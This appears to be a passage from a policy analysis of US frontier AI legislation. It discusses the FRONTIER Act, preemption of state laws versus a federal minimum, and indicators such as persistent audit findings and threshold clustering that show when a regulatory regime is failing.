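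In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic soon promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Part of the criticism also applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which has the same numerical thresholds and rules out other federal methods of stopping a model because it is dangerous. But the FRONTIER Act covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

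### One national standard or a federal minimum

A federal law can preempt (override) state laws on the same subject or set a minimum that states may exceed. Londono (2026) argues for preemption in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute blog post, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Different reporting deadlines are not much of a problem, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. Separate audits would cost more. If ten states each required a $2 million audit every year, a developer would pay $20 million a year, or about 6 percent of annual AI spending for a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier and 0.6 percent for one at the bottom of the very large tier.

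A single federal standard would also avoid making ten state agencies compete for experts whom even one federal agency would struggle to hire. A legislature that represents the whole country would decide the standard. At present, a California rule can change a product for customers in Ohio, who can't vote in California.

Supporters of a federal minimum can point out that three states have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has passed none. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate in September not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal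 framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override of state law would make it do more harm than good.

State experience is also useful to Congress. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice and sees consequences for AI governance well beyond the state. A federal agency can copy California's method for judging safety frameworks if it works well, and if it fails, the other states will not all have made the same mistake.

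The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override but dropped the three-year limit. States could no longer impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and apply general laws. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, although a court might ask whether obligations that already exist are "new."

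Read literally, the bill could also leave a gap. It does not delay the override of state powers, so states could lose them as soon as it became law. Large developers would not need a federal framework or audit for another year, and officials would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system. The bill also does not restore state powers if a court strikes down the federal duties. Congress could avoid both problems by ending each state duty only when an equivalent federal duty is in force.

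A uniform rule makes most sense for definitions, forms and reporting deadlines, where much of the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. For the required level of safety, a federal minimum is better until the federal regulator has shown that it can do the job. Congress seems to be moving that way. The Senate's September draft would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported, but none of the three main bills in early December would override stronger state laws.

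### Signs that a regime is failing

Catastrophes are too rare to show in time whether a law is working, so lawmakers need signs they can check every year.

Findings that stay open are one warning sign that oversight is not working, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank. How long they have been open is more informative than how many there are, because a strict verifier will find more problems than a lenient one. Forty findings that developers usually fix within a month are less worrying than five that have been open for a year. Under the FRONTIER Act's schedule, a recommendation that appears in two regular reports in a row has probably been open for about six months. The remedy is to have a restriction take effect automatically if the problem appears in a third report, unless a named official explains in writing why it should not.

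Companies may also cluster just below a coverage threshold. There are too few frontier developers for the statistical tests that economists have used on banks, so officials would have to look at individual decisions. They might ask why a training run stopped at 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or why a developer moved its research to a partner that does not count as an affiliate. If avoidance is the likely reason, the regulator should be able to designate the developer individually. It should also make duties increase in smaller steps.

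If a verifier never objects, the companies it checks may all be excellent, but this becomes harder to believe as the favorable assessments add up. Suppose one assessment in five should find a serious weakness. Five very large developers would receive ten regular assessments a year between them. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten are correctly favorable is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Over two years, it falls to about 1 percent. Officials could then have a second team repeat some of the work, and could also give verifiers a test model with a hidden fault to see who finds it. A verifier that repeatedly misses such faults should lose its license.

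A single year without a refusal also reveals little about an approval authority. With the error rates from the earlier example, an authority would refuse 6.5 percent of models. If it reviewed 24 a year, it would have about a 20 percent chance of refusing none in one year, but a chance below 1 percent of refusing none in three. If three years pass without a refusal, the authority may be approving models automatically, or developers may be withdrawing weak ones before a decision, so it should publish withdrawals too. If it refuses everything, it should test some older models that people have used safely for years. A test that fails those as well is too strict or measures the wrong thing. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress could watch for a similar pattern in hearings on emergency orders, such as the Secretary upholding every order.

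Rules can also stop fitting the products that people use. The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used to train a single model. A developer could combine ten specialized models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, into one product. Training them would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but none would count as a "frontier model." Once a year, officials could apply every definition and required test to the ten most widely used AI products. If a rule no longer covers most of the products it was written for, the agency should have to propose a replacement within a fixed period, such as 90 days.
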